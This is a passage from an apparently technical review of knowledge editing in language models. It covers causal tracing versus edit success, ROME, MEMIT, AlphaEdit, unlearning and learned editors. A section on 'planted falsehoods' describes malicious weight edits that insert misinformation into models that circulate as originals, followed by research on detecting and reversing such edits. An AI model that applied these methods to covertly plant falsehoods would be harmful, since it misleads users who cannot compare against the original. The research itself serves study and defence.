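ROME's success in the middle layers shows that an edit can work in the layers that tracing identifies on average, but not that tracing a particular fact helps to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested whether it helps, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, already completed correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, a choice based on tracing averaged over many facts. For individual facts, tracing often identified other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

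The team edited every fact with ROME at each of nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. If the new false answer has probability $p$ before the edit and $p'$ after it, the *rewrite score* is

$$\frac{p'-p}{1-p}$$

They also divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery of the original probability. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts with a large tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

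In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, which measures editing success, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained alone.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the 94.7% of variance explained by layer must therefore come from the difference between layer 28 and the rest, and scores so near the maximum leave little variation for tracing to predict. But high scores cannot explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues found the same thing when they scored success on paraphrases or on neighbouring subjects, and when they used zsRE or GPT-2 XL. They also tried other tasks and editing methods, for which the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance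 on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2%.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

Inserting a false answer differs from causal tracing in several ways. Tracing adds noise to the subject and measures the return of the *right* answer. Hase and colleagues varied the editing task to find out whether one of these differences obscured a connection between tracing results and editing success.

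| Task | Input during the edit | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard task) | Normal prompt | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal prompt | Bring out the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Normal prompt | Make the right answer less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Normal prompt | Make the right answer more likely |
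| Fact Forcing | Prompt with a noisy subject | Make the right answer more likely |

Tracing hardly helped with erasing or strengthening a fact, the tasks where its location might be expected to matter most. The clearest positive relationship appeared in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3% more of the variance than the layer alone, a small but statistically significant gain. The noisy input probably caused this relationship, because Fact Amplification has the same goal without the noise and showed no such gain. Fact Forcing, which edits a model to recall a fact from noisy input, has little practical use. Even in this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

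### Why edits succeed away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing involve different questions. Tracing shows which hidden states carry information about the answer while the model runs. Editing requires knowing which weights can change that answer, and these could be earlier or later in the model than those states.

Examples from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, support this distinction. They traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL using several wordings.

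| Prompt | Layer that tracing selects |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL computes exactly the same hidden states for those words in both prompts, because a token's hidden states don't depend on later tokens. If the traced peak lies on the subject, as it does on average, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the rest of the computation uses those states, or from chance in the added noise. Either way, the selected layer cannot simply be where the fact is stored. Five prompts are too few to show how common such shifts are.

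Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Because the layers' contributions add up, a large enough contribution at layer 6 could outweigh those of layers 16–20, and a later layer could likewise cancel an earlier one. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng's conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but extends it well beyond the middle. Hase and colleagues acknowledge, however, that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters ought to matter.

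Benz and colleagues saw what looks like overriding, though also in a single example. They converted the hidden state after each layer into token probabilities, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. An edit that replaced only the stored birthplace should have produced the new answer at about the same depth as the old one. The early appearance suggests that the edit forces the new answer directly. This fits how ROME works, because it searches for any vector that makes the target answer likely and does not require that vector to resemble a naturally learned fact.

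A broader objection applies to any argument that infers location from successful editing. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

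The advantage disappeared when the team improved the edit by training a rank-one weight change for each set of heads instead of using the fixed vectors. Editing the chosen heads then worked about as well as training the whole model, and editing random heads often worked just as well. The original comparison had been unfair because it used the same activation statistics to select the heads and to compute the vectors. When the team edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, five matched training the whole model, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection. If an edit works equally well in several unrelated places, its success in one of them is weak evidence of where the behaviour is stored. The experiment concerns a general tendency, though, and a single fact might be less spread out.

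### Choosing a layer in practice

Hase's result concerns differences between individual facts. Tracing does give useful guidance when averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME performs better than at other positions. Park and Jo inserted 500 facts at once into masked diffusion models and also had the most success at that token. Success dropped sharply at positions after the subject. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose each model's layers by testing them.

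*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a closer match between tracing effects and editing success in models that take spoken input. Word positions and layers with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. The best edits were anchored on the first word of the subject in the audio encoder and on the last word in the language part. The comparison covers a handful of positions and layers, so it supports using tracing to find a good region to edit and does not contradict the result for individual facts.

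If tracing a fact doesn't help choose where to edit it, an editor might edit every fact at the same layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this by editing each fact at every layer, then comparing the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole test set. Across three models and five sets of edits, the single layer usually worked nearly as well. The best single layer varied from model to model but depended little on the data.

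Finding that layer by trial takes many edits, so the team proposed a shortcut. For a small sample of facts, they compute the gradient of the loss for the old answer and for the new one, and choose the layer where the two gradients agree most:

$$L^*=\arg\max_L\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old}_i)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new}_i)$$

Here $\theta_L$ stands for the weights of layer $L$. The method makes no edits and ran at least 30 times faster than trying every layer. The table gives the reliability of edits to GPT-2 XL with R-ROME, a variant of ROME. The texts in WikiBio are longer than those in CounterFact.

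| How the layer was chosen | WikiBio | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact, found by trial | 89.0% | 100% |
| Best single layer, found by trial | 82.6% | 98.7% |
| Single layer, by gradients | 74.8% | 95.9% |
| Single layer, by causal tracing | 68.9% | 94.2% |

The gradient method beats tracing on both sets but misses the best single layer, by a wide margin on WikiBio. Its average advantage over tracing on GPT-2 XL was only about 2% on an overall score that combines several criteria. Datta and colleagues found that tracing did better than random choice. How much the choice of layer matters depends on the model. On zsRE, moving from random layers to the gradient method's choice raised reliability from 85% to 99% in GPT-2 XL, but only from 95.8% to 96.3% in LLaMA2-7B.

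### When the old fact has to disappear

Most of these tests measure whether the model gives the new answer. An edit that overrides the old fact without erasing it can pass them, just as an image generator can stop drawing a style when prompted for it but still be able to draw it. Location may matter more when the old information must be removed.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing selects the wrong components. It ranks components by their effect on the final output, so it may favour those that many facts share for turning stored information into an answer. They instead locate the layers where the information first appears. For a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the model's activations at each layer. To give 16 or 64 of the athletes a different sport, they fine-tuned only the MLP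 layers across which the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. The answers in CounterFact do not fall into a few categories, so for that dataset they traced which MLP layers fed the components that write out the answer.

They compared this with fine-tuning an equal number of weights selected by causal tracing or at random, and with fine-tuning the whole model. The tests were harder than usual. One asked for the fact in multiple-choice form, and another retrained the edited model on the original answers for half of the edited facts to see whether the original answers for the other half also returned. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, edits to the lookup layers withstood these tests better than the alternatives, while edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. This is compatible with Hase's finding, because Guo and colleagues used a different way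 of locating facts and a stricter standard of success. Their method requires manual analysis for each kind of fact.

All these studies are limited because nobody knows where a trained model really stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing methods to try to remove the details of three groups while keeping the others.

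Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight holding the unwanted details shows a stronger sign of the edit than a randomly chosen weight elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. When the methods removed email addresses from the smaller model, none scored much above 0.5 without being told which weights held the addresses. The most precise of these, a gradient method called SimNPO, reached only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses very well. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, was also imprecise and suppressed them least effectively. A simple gradient method restricted to the right weights scored 0.915, but that score follows almost automatically from the restriction.

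In a later and more informative test, Boglioni and colleagues briefly retrained each edited model on other people's details, then queried it 200 times about each person it should have forgotten. The AlphaEdit model output many of the email addresses, the SimNPO model output some, and the model edited at the known location output the fewest. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO did as well as editing at the known location, so precise editing is not the only way to make a removal last.

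The planted details are an artificial case. Ordinary training does not confine a person's details to a random scatter of weights, and a method such as AlphaEdit could not have isolated those weights because it edits whole matrices in a few layers. The experiment shows that knowing the location can make erasure last, but it does not show that facts in ordinary models have a location precise enough to find. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have one, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training so that nobody has to search for it later.

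## Rewriting facts in a language model: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Edits to the middle MLP layers change a language model's answers, whatever causal tracing shows about where a fact is stored. Three closely related methods make such edits by solving for a new $W_{proj}$, the second matrix of an MLP layer. ROME inserts one fact into one layer. MEMIT inserts thousands of facts across several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that have little effect on the model's other knowledge.

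### How ROME inserts a fact

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME treats $W_{proj}$ as an associative memory, as Bau and colleagues treated a layer of a GAN. In the GAN work, users marked pictures to supply the key and the value. In ROME, Meng and colleagues compute both from text.

1. *Choose the key.* The model generates 50 random texts $x_j$, each 2 to 10 tokens long, and ROME places each one before the subject $s$, "The Space Needle". It records the activation $k$ that enters $W_{proj}$ at the subject's last token and averages over the texts, because the activation varies with what comes before:

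$$k_*=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x_j+s)$$

2. *Choose the value.* Gradient descent searches for a vector $z$ that makes the model say "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. With $o_*$ for the new answer, $p$ for the prompt to edit, $p'$ for the prompt "The Space Needle is a" and $P_z$ for the model's probabilities after the replacement, the search minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z[o_*\mid x_j+p]+D_{KL}\big(P_z[\cdot\mid p']\,\|\,P[\cdot\mid p']\big)$$

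The best $z$ becomes $v_*$. No weight has changed so far.

3. *Insert the pair.* The rank-one update $W+\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ makes the matrix return $v_*$ for $k_*$. A GAN layer needed a search for $\Lambda$, but the output of $W_{proj}$ is linear in its weights, so the exact formula applies. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ once per layer, from Wikipedia text.

The key identifies the subject but not the question that follows, so the value has to encode the new location and everything else the layer used to contribute about the building. The second term of the loss protects some of this information by preserving the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. That term uses only one prompt, so the loss doesn't directly protect the architect or the year of construction.

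### ROME against fine-tuning and hypernetworks

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning one layer, with and without a limit on how much each weight could change. They also tested two hypernetworks, KE from De Cao and colleagues and MEND from Mitchell and colleagues.

On 10,000 zsRE records, edited one at a time in GPT-2 XL, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Unconstrained fine-tuning reached 99.6%, and a MEND editor trained on zsRE reached 99.4%. Versions of KE and MEND trained on zsRE gave the new answer to paraphrased questions more often than ROME did, in 90.0% and 99.3% of cases respectively. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed for any method, so these results give little reason to prefer ROME.

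The differences between the methods are far clearer on CounterFact. In the table, efficacy is the score on the edited prompt, and paraphrase is the score on rewordings of that prompt. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | GPT-J: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
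| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, limited | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | – | – | – |
| KE trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | – | – | – |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | – | – | – |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning without a limit spread the new answer to other subjects. The limit prevented this but made the edits generalise less well. Training the hypernetworks on CounterFact made the trade-off more extreme, as they handled rewordings about as well as ROME but also gave the new answer for nearly every neighbour. Only ROME scored well on all three measures, though its edits were weaker on rewordings than the table suggests. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average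 of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by only 63 points on rewordings.

Longer passages show the same difference. The team edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. After a ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. After KE and MEND edits, it gave medicine as Millikan's field too. The vaccine claim fits the edit but wasn't part of it, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible but made-up facts of this kind.

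Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from limited fine-tuning after 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency score, which detects repetition, had hardly changed.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME satisfies one exact demand at a time. In GPT-J it worked well for about ten successive edits and began to degrade at 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the exact demand with a compromise. MEMIT puts the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and their desired values in $M_1$, and minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together:

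$$W_1=\arg\min_W\|WK_0-M_0\|^2+\|WK_1-M_1\|^2$$

If training left the original matrix $W_0$ at the optimum for the old pairs, the normal equations give the change

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\left(C_0+K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-W_0K_1$$

Here $R$ is the error of the old matrix on the new facts. Nobody has a list of the old keys, so MEMIT sets $C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb E[kk^\top]$, estimating the average from a sample of text. A larger $\lambda$ protects old knowledge more strongly and weakens the edits; the best balance in GPT-J was around $10^4$. With one new fact, $\Delta$ has the same direction as ROME's update, multiplied by

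$$\frac{k^\top C_0^{-1}k}{1+k^\top C_0^{-1}k}$$

which is always below 1. MEMIT thus stops a little short of the target that ROME meets exactly, which probably explains why ROME generalized better when there were only a few edits.

MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, on the principle that smaller changes to each matrix do less harm. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, where tracing had shown the MLP layers to matter most. For each fact $i$, it first finds a hidden state $z_i$ at the top layer, $L=8$, that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. Layer $l$ has to add

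$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac{z_i-h_i^{(L)}}{L-l+1}$$

to its present output for the fact, where $h_i^{(L)}$ is the current hidden state at layer 8. Layer 3 therefore aims to supply a sixth of the required change. MEMIT runs the model again, because the edit has altered the activations in the layers above, and asks layer 4 for a fifth of what is still missing. Layer 8 has to supply all that remains. Editing more layers improved efficacy, generality and locality together, while editing late MLP layers or attention gave considerably worse results.

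The table shows GPT-J's scores, in per cent, after 10,000 edits. Fine-tuning here includes a penalty on large weights. "Unrelated" is the accuracy on a random other fact, and the times are for all the edits together.

| Method | zsRE: efficacy | Paraphrase | Unrelated | CounterFact: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | – |
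| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 29 minutes |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 98 seconds |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 12.3 hours |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 7.4 hours |

ROME's three CounterFact scores are about 50%, as expected from choosing at random between the old and new answers. On zsRE, the ROME-edited model answered fewer than 1% of unrelated questions correctly, which confirms that the edits damaged it. MEND's update, by contrast, had almost no effect at this scale, so its scores nearly match those of the unedited model. Fine-tuning scored reasonably well on CounterFact but left the model unable to write usable text.

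The running times also need careful interpretation. MEND's 98 seconds exclude the time spent training its hypernetwork, and its edits had no effect. ROME takes about four seconds per fact and has to process the facts in order. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, but about 6.5 of those were spent computing the vectors $z_i$ one after another, and they could be computed in parallel because they don't depend on each other. With the vectors already computed, inserting all 10,000 facts took 54 minutes.

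MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, where 10,000 CounterFact edits reached 97.2% efficacy, 82.2% on paraphrases and 70.8% on neighbours. Meng and colleagues also inserted true facts into GPT-J. Edits containing the results of the American elections of November 2022 reached 100% efficacy and 94% on paraphrases. Edits stating which constellation each of 289 stars belongs to raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%, so MEMIT did not always insert every fact, even from a small set.

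### AlphaEdit: looking for unused directions

MEMIT's compromise leaves some error on the old facts, and the errors accumulate over successive batches of edits. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues proposed avoiding the compromise by allowing only changes that leave the output for every preserved key unchanged. If the columns of $K_0$ are the preserved keys, the change has to satisfy $\Delta K_0=0$. A nonzero change can satisfy this only if some direction in key space is at right angles to every preserved key. Together these directions form the *null space*.

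To find it, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero is a direction that no preserved key uses. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$ projects any change onto the null space, because $\Delta PK_0=0$ whatever $\Delta$ is. The method then needs no term for the old knowledge and minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

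The first term fits the new facts, whose target values are $V_1$, and the second keeps the change small. The third protects facts from earlier batches, whose keys are $K_p$. AlphaEdit computes $P$ once, before any editing, so the projection does not cover these earlier edits and only a penalty protects them. The solution is

$$\Delta P=RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I\right)^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-WK_1$$

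The small example from the GAN edits shows when such a direction exists. The matrix $(1,2)$ should return 5 instead of 1 for the key $(1,0)$ and still return 3 for $(1,1)$. With only one key to preserve,

$$K_0K_0^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is $(1,-1)$, so the edit can move freely along it. Ignoring the penalty on size, AlphaEdit adds $4\,(1,-1)$ and arrives at $(5,-2)$, which returns 5 and 3 as required.

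When the key $(0,1)$ also has to keep its value of 2, the matrix becomes

$$K_0K_0^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues of about 2.62 and 0.38. Neither is zero, so $P=0$ and the method can change nothing at all. The way out is to treat the smaller eigenvalue as if it were zero. Its eigenvector is proportional to $(1,-0.62)$, and moving along it until $(1,0)$ returns 5 gives the matrix $(5,-0.47)$. The other two outputs are then 4.53 instead of 3 and −0.47 instead of 2. The squared damage is 8.4, just above the minimum of 8 that any edit must cause. In general, a change of squared length $s$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ adds $\mu s$ to the squared error on the preserved keys, so small eigenvalues mark the cheap directions.

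Real layers resemble the three-key case. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0K_0^\top$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than a key has entries, and its eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. They therefore keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below 0.01. As a result, their proof that preserved outputs cannot change holds only approximately, and only for knowledge that the sample represents.

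### AlphaEdit's results and a replication

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. RECT, one of their baselines, adds regularization to protect a model's general abilities.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | GPT-J: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
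| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit's gain is very large on LLaMA3, where the older methods' scores had fallen towards chance, and modest on GPT-J, where MEMIT and RECT still worked. On zsRE, AlphaEdit reached 94.5% efficacy on LLaMA3, compared with 34.6% for MEMIT and 86.1% for RECT. LLaMA3's scores on six general language tasks held steady through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, but with the other methods they were approaching zero by 2,000. LLaMA3's neighbourhood score still fell by more than 20 points, so the projection did not protect many of the facts most similar to the edited ones.

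AlphaEdit's advantage is small when there are few edits. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) made 50 successive edits to a small Llama model about household objects, for example that a butter knife is for tightening screws, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. AlphaEdit scored 93% on the edited questions, MEMIT 90%, ROME 88% and MEND 86%. As the number of edits rose to 200, AlphaEdit's performance declined more than that of the other methods, contrary to what the CounterFact results suggest.

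Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and got almost the same efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores on the three original models as Fang and colleagues had reported. However, fluency was 8–15% lower than reported, and on some models the generated text matched the new fact far less well. This was probably due in part to a fault in the code that generates text. Replacing that code brought the unedited models' scores close to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or the remaining code caused this. Until the cause is known, AlphaEdit's high scores show only that an edited model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, which doesn't establish that it can still write coherently about the new fact.

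Suresh and Hariharan also tried AlphaEdit on newer models. Qwen2.5-3B did very well, with 99.8% efficacy and a neighbourhood score that fell only from 84% to 80%. Gemma-2-2B reached 45% efficacy on CounterFact and under 1% on zsRE. They suspect the cause is a normalization step that Gemma-2 applies after each MLP layer, which rescales whatever the edit adds. Phi-3 scored near 50% on all three CounterFact measures, but it had done so before editing as well, so those scores are little evidence of AlphaEdit's effect. Its zsRE scores fell from 2–3% to almost zero after editing. In longer runs, all four models in that test had fallen to about 50% efficacy by 5,000 edits.

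### Planted falsehoods

Every CounterFact edit inserts a falsehood, so the benchmark results also measure how well these methods would work for someone trying to spread false information. Meng and colleagues warned of this misuse in both the ROME and MEMIT papers. An edit needs little computing power and can use just one example, and the altered model can then circulate as if it were the original.

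*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the risk of malicious edits that introduce misinformation, bias or unsafe answers. Some of its questions require several steps of reasoning from a planted fact. On single-step questions, ROME raised the share of planted answers from about 22% to 99% in Llama3-8B, and from 21% to 99% in Qwen2.5-7B. Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits are hard to notice because they largely preserve a model's general abilities. However, locality scores for ROME and MEMIT were only between 37% and 50%, so many answers outside the edit changed too. Someone who could compare the edited model with the original on such questions would have a good chance of noticing, but a user with only the edited copy could not make that comparison.

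### Finding and undoing an edit

Early detectors were little help to such a user. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, points out that they required a set of known edits to learn from and a list of suspect facts to check. The one available method for reversing edits worked only on those made through the prompt, which do not change the model's weights.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for traces of edits in the weights. They made 600 edited versions of one matrix, put each into the model in turn, and trained a single layer to output the planted answer in response to a fixed, meaningless input. Given a new ROME-edited matrix, the trained model output the planted answer 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and it did nearly as well on kinds of fact absent from the training set. However, the 600 versions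 came from editing the original model, and a defender who has that model can compare its weights with the edited ones directly.

Their method of reversal needs neither the original nor any training. The singular value decomposition writes the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ to the smallest:

$$W'=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

A ROME edit is itself a rank-one matrix, and it has to be strong enough to override the model's original output. In GPT-2 XL, it nearly matched the first piece (cosine similarity 0.98). Youssef and colleagues therefore delete the first $k$ pieces and keep the rest. They tested this on 310 single edits and counted how often the next token reverted to the unedited model's prediction.

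| Model | Original output restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL ($k=11$) | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J ($k=14$) | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B ($k=15$) | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B ($k=13$) | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the planted answer is easier than restoring the old one, and both are harder in the newer models, where the edit is spread over several pieces. In LLaMA3, the similarity between the edit and the first piece was only 0.20. The deletion did not lower LLaMA3's scores on six general tasks. Deletion can also reveal whether a matrix has been edited. As $k$ went from 0 to 15, GPT-J produced an average of 2.5 different continuations of an ordinary text if its matrix had been edited and 1.4 if it had not. The difference was much smaller for LLaMA3, at 1.8 and 1.4.

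Deleting whole pieces removes every edit in the matrix, including wanted corrections. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo only chosen edits. Their method keeps the large pieces but multiplies each entry of $u_i$ and $v_i$ by a learned number between 0 and 1. It trains these numbers until the model's answers about the chosen facts match those it gives with the large pieces removed. The user has to specify which facts to reverse, but doesn't need the original model or a list of the other edits.

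In the main test, Jiang and colleagues made 100 CounterFact edits and then reversed 50 of them. The table shows how often the next token matched the original model's on the reversed facts, and how often it matched the edited model's on the other 50.

| Edits made with | GPT-2 XL: reversed | Kept | LLaMA3-8B: reversed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% | 74% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
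| AlphaEdit | 84% | 84% | 50% | 57% |

On LLaMA3, undoing half of the MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits thus disturbed more than 40% of the rest. Jiang and colleagues did better there with a simpler method. They used AlphaEdit to push the chosen facts back towards their old answers, which reversed about as many edits and kept 77–91% of the others. On zsRE, the learned numbers usually preserved more of the remaining edits than this second round of editing, but on LLaMA3 they still kept only about half of those made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

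## Learned editors: networks trained to produce the weight change

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a weight change from a formula, whereas a learned editor is a network trained on many practice edits to produce one. The training loss is lower when the new answer carries over to rewordings of the prompt (generality) and higher when unrelated answers change (locality).

### Training a model to be easy to correct

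The first method of this kind had no separate editor. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, trained the model itself so that a few gradient steps would correct a mistake. If $y_{ref}$ is the desired label for input $x$, the steps reduce

$$l_e(\theta)=\max_y \log p(y\mid x,\theta)-\log p(y_{ref}\mid x,\theta)$$

and stop when it reaches zero, because $y_{ref}$ is then the model's top choice. Call the weights after these steps $\hat\theta$. Editable Training chooses the starting weights $\theta$ to minimize

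$$L_{base}(\theta)+c_{edit}\max\big(0,\,l_e(\hat\theta)\big)+c_{loc}\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,\hat\theta)\big)$$

The first term is the model's ordinary training loss. The second is positive if the edit has not succeeded within the allowed number of steps (ten in the first experiment), and the third measures how much the edit changes other predictions. Since $\hat\theta$ is computed from $\theta$ in differentiable steps, training can backpropagate through the whole edit.

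The team tested image classifiers by assigning random labels to 1,000 pictures, one edit at a time, and measuring the *drawdown*, the change in the error rate on the full test set. For translation, they measured the loss in BLEU, a score for similarity to a reference translation.

| Task and model | Before editing: ordinary | Editable | Drawdown: ordinary | Editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.30% error | 6.31% | 1.77 | 0.86 |
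| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.75% error | 30.61% | 2.80 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 24.33% error | 24.38% | 1.67 | 0.96 |
| German to English | 34.77 BLEU | 34.80 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

Editable Training made the models easier to edit with almost no loss of quality. But the ImageNet results come from editing an extra layer added to each network. When the edits changed an existing part of ResNet-18 instead, Editable Training lowered the drawdown only from 3.89 to 3.78. Drawdown also misses damage that cancels out. De Cao and colleagues objected that a stable error rate doesn't show that individual predictions stayed the same.

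Editable Training alters the model before anyone requests an edit, and it needs a second copy of the original model for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues could not fit the method on their hardware for models with 2.7 billion or more weights.

### KnowledgeEditor

De Cao and colleagues left the model alone and trained a hypernetwork to edit it. Their KnowledgeEditor uses an LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, to process the question, the old answer and the new one. From the result it computes a mask $\hat\alpha$, an offset $\hat\beta$ and a scale $s$ for each weight matrix, and changes the matrix by

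$$\Delta W=s\,\big(\hat\alpha\odot\nabla_W L+\hat\beta\big)$$

The hypernetwork stays small because the mask and the offset are both outer products. Training minimizes the loss on the new answer while keeping the change in other predictions, measured by KL divergence, below a limit. Whenever more than 90% of practice edits succeed, the limit drops by a fifth.

On the fact-checking model where fine-tuning had made only narrow edits, KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 98.8% of edits and preserved 98.1% of other predictions. The new verdict carried over to 83% of paraphrases, or 95% when the editor's training included paraphrases. KnowledgeEditor failed on larger models, and Mitchell and colleagues designed MEND to scale further.

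### MEND: rewriting the gradient

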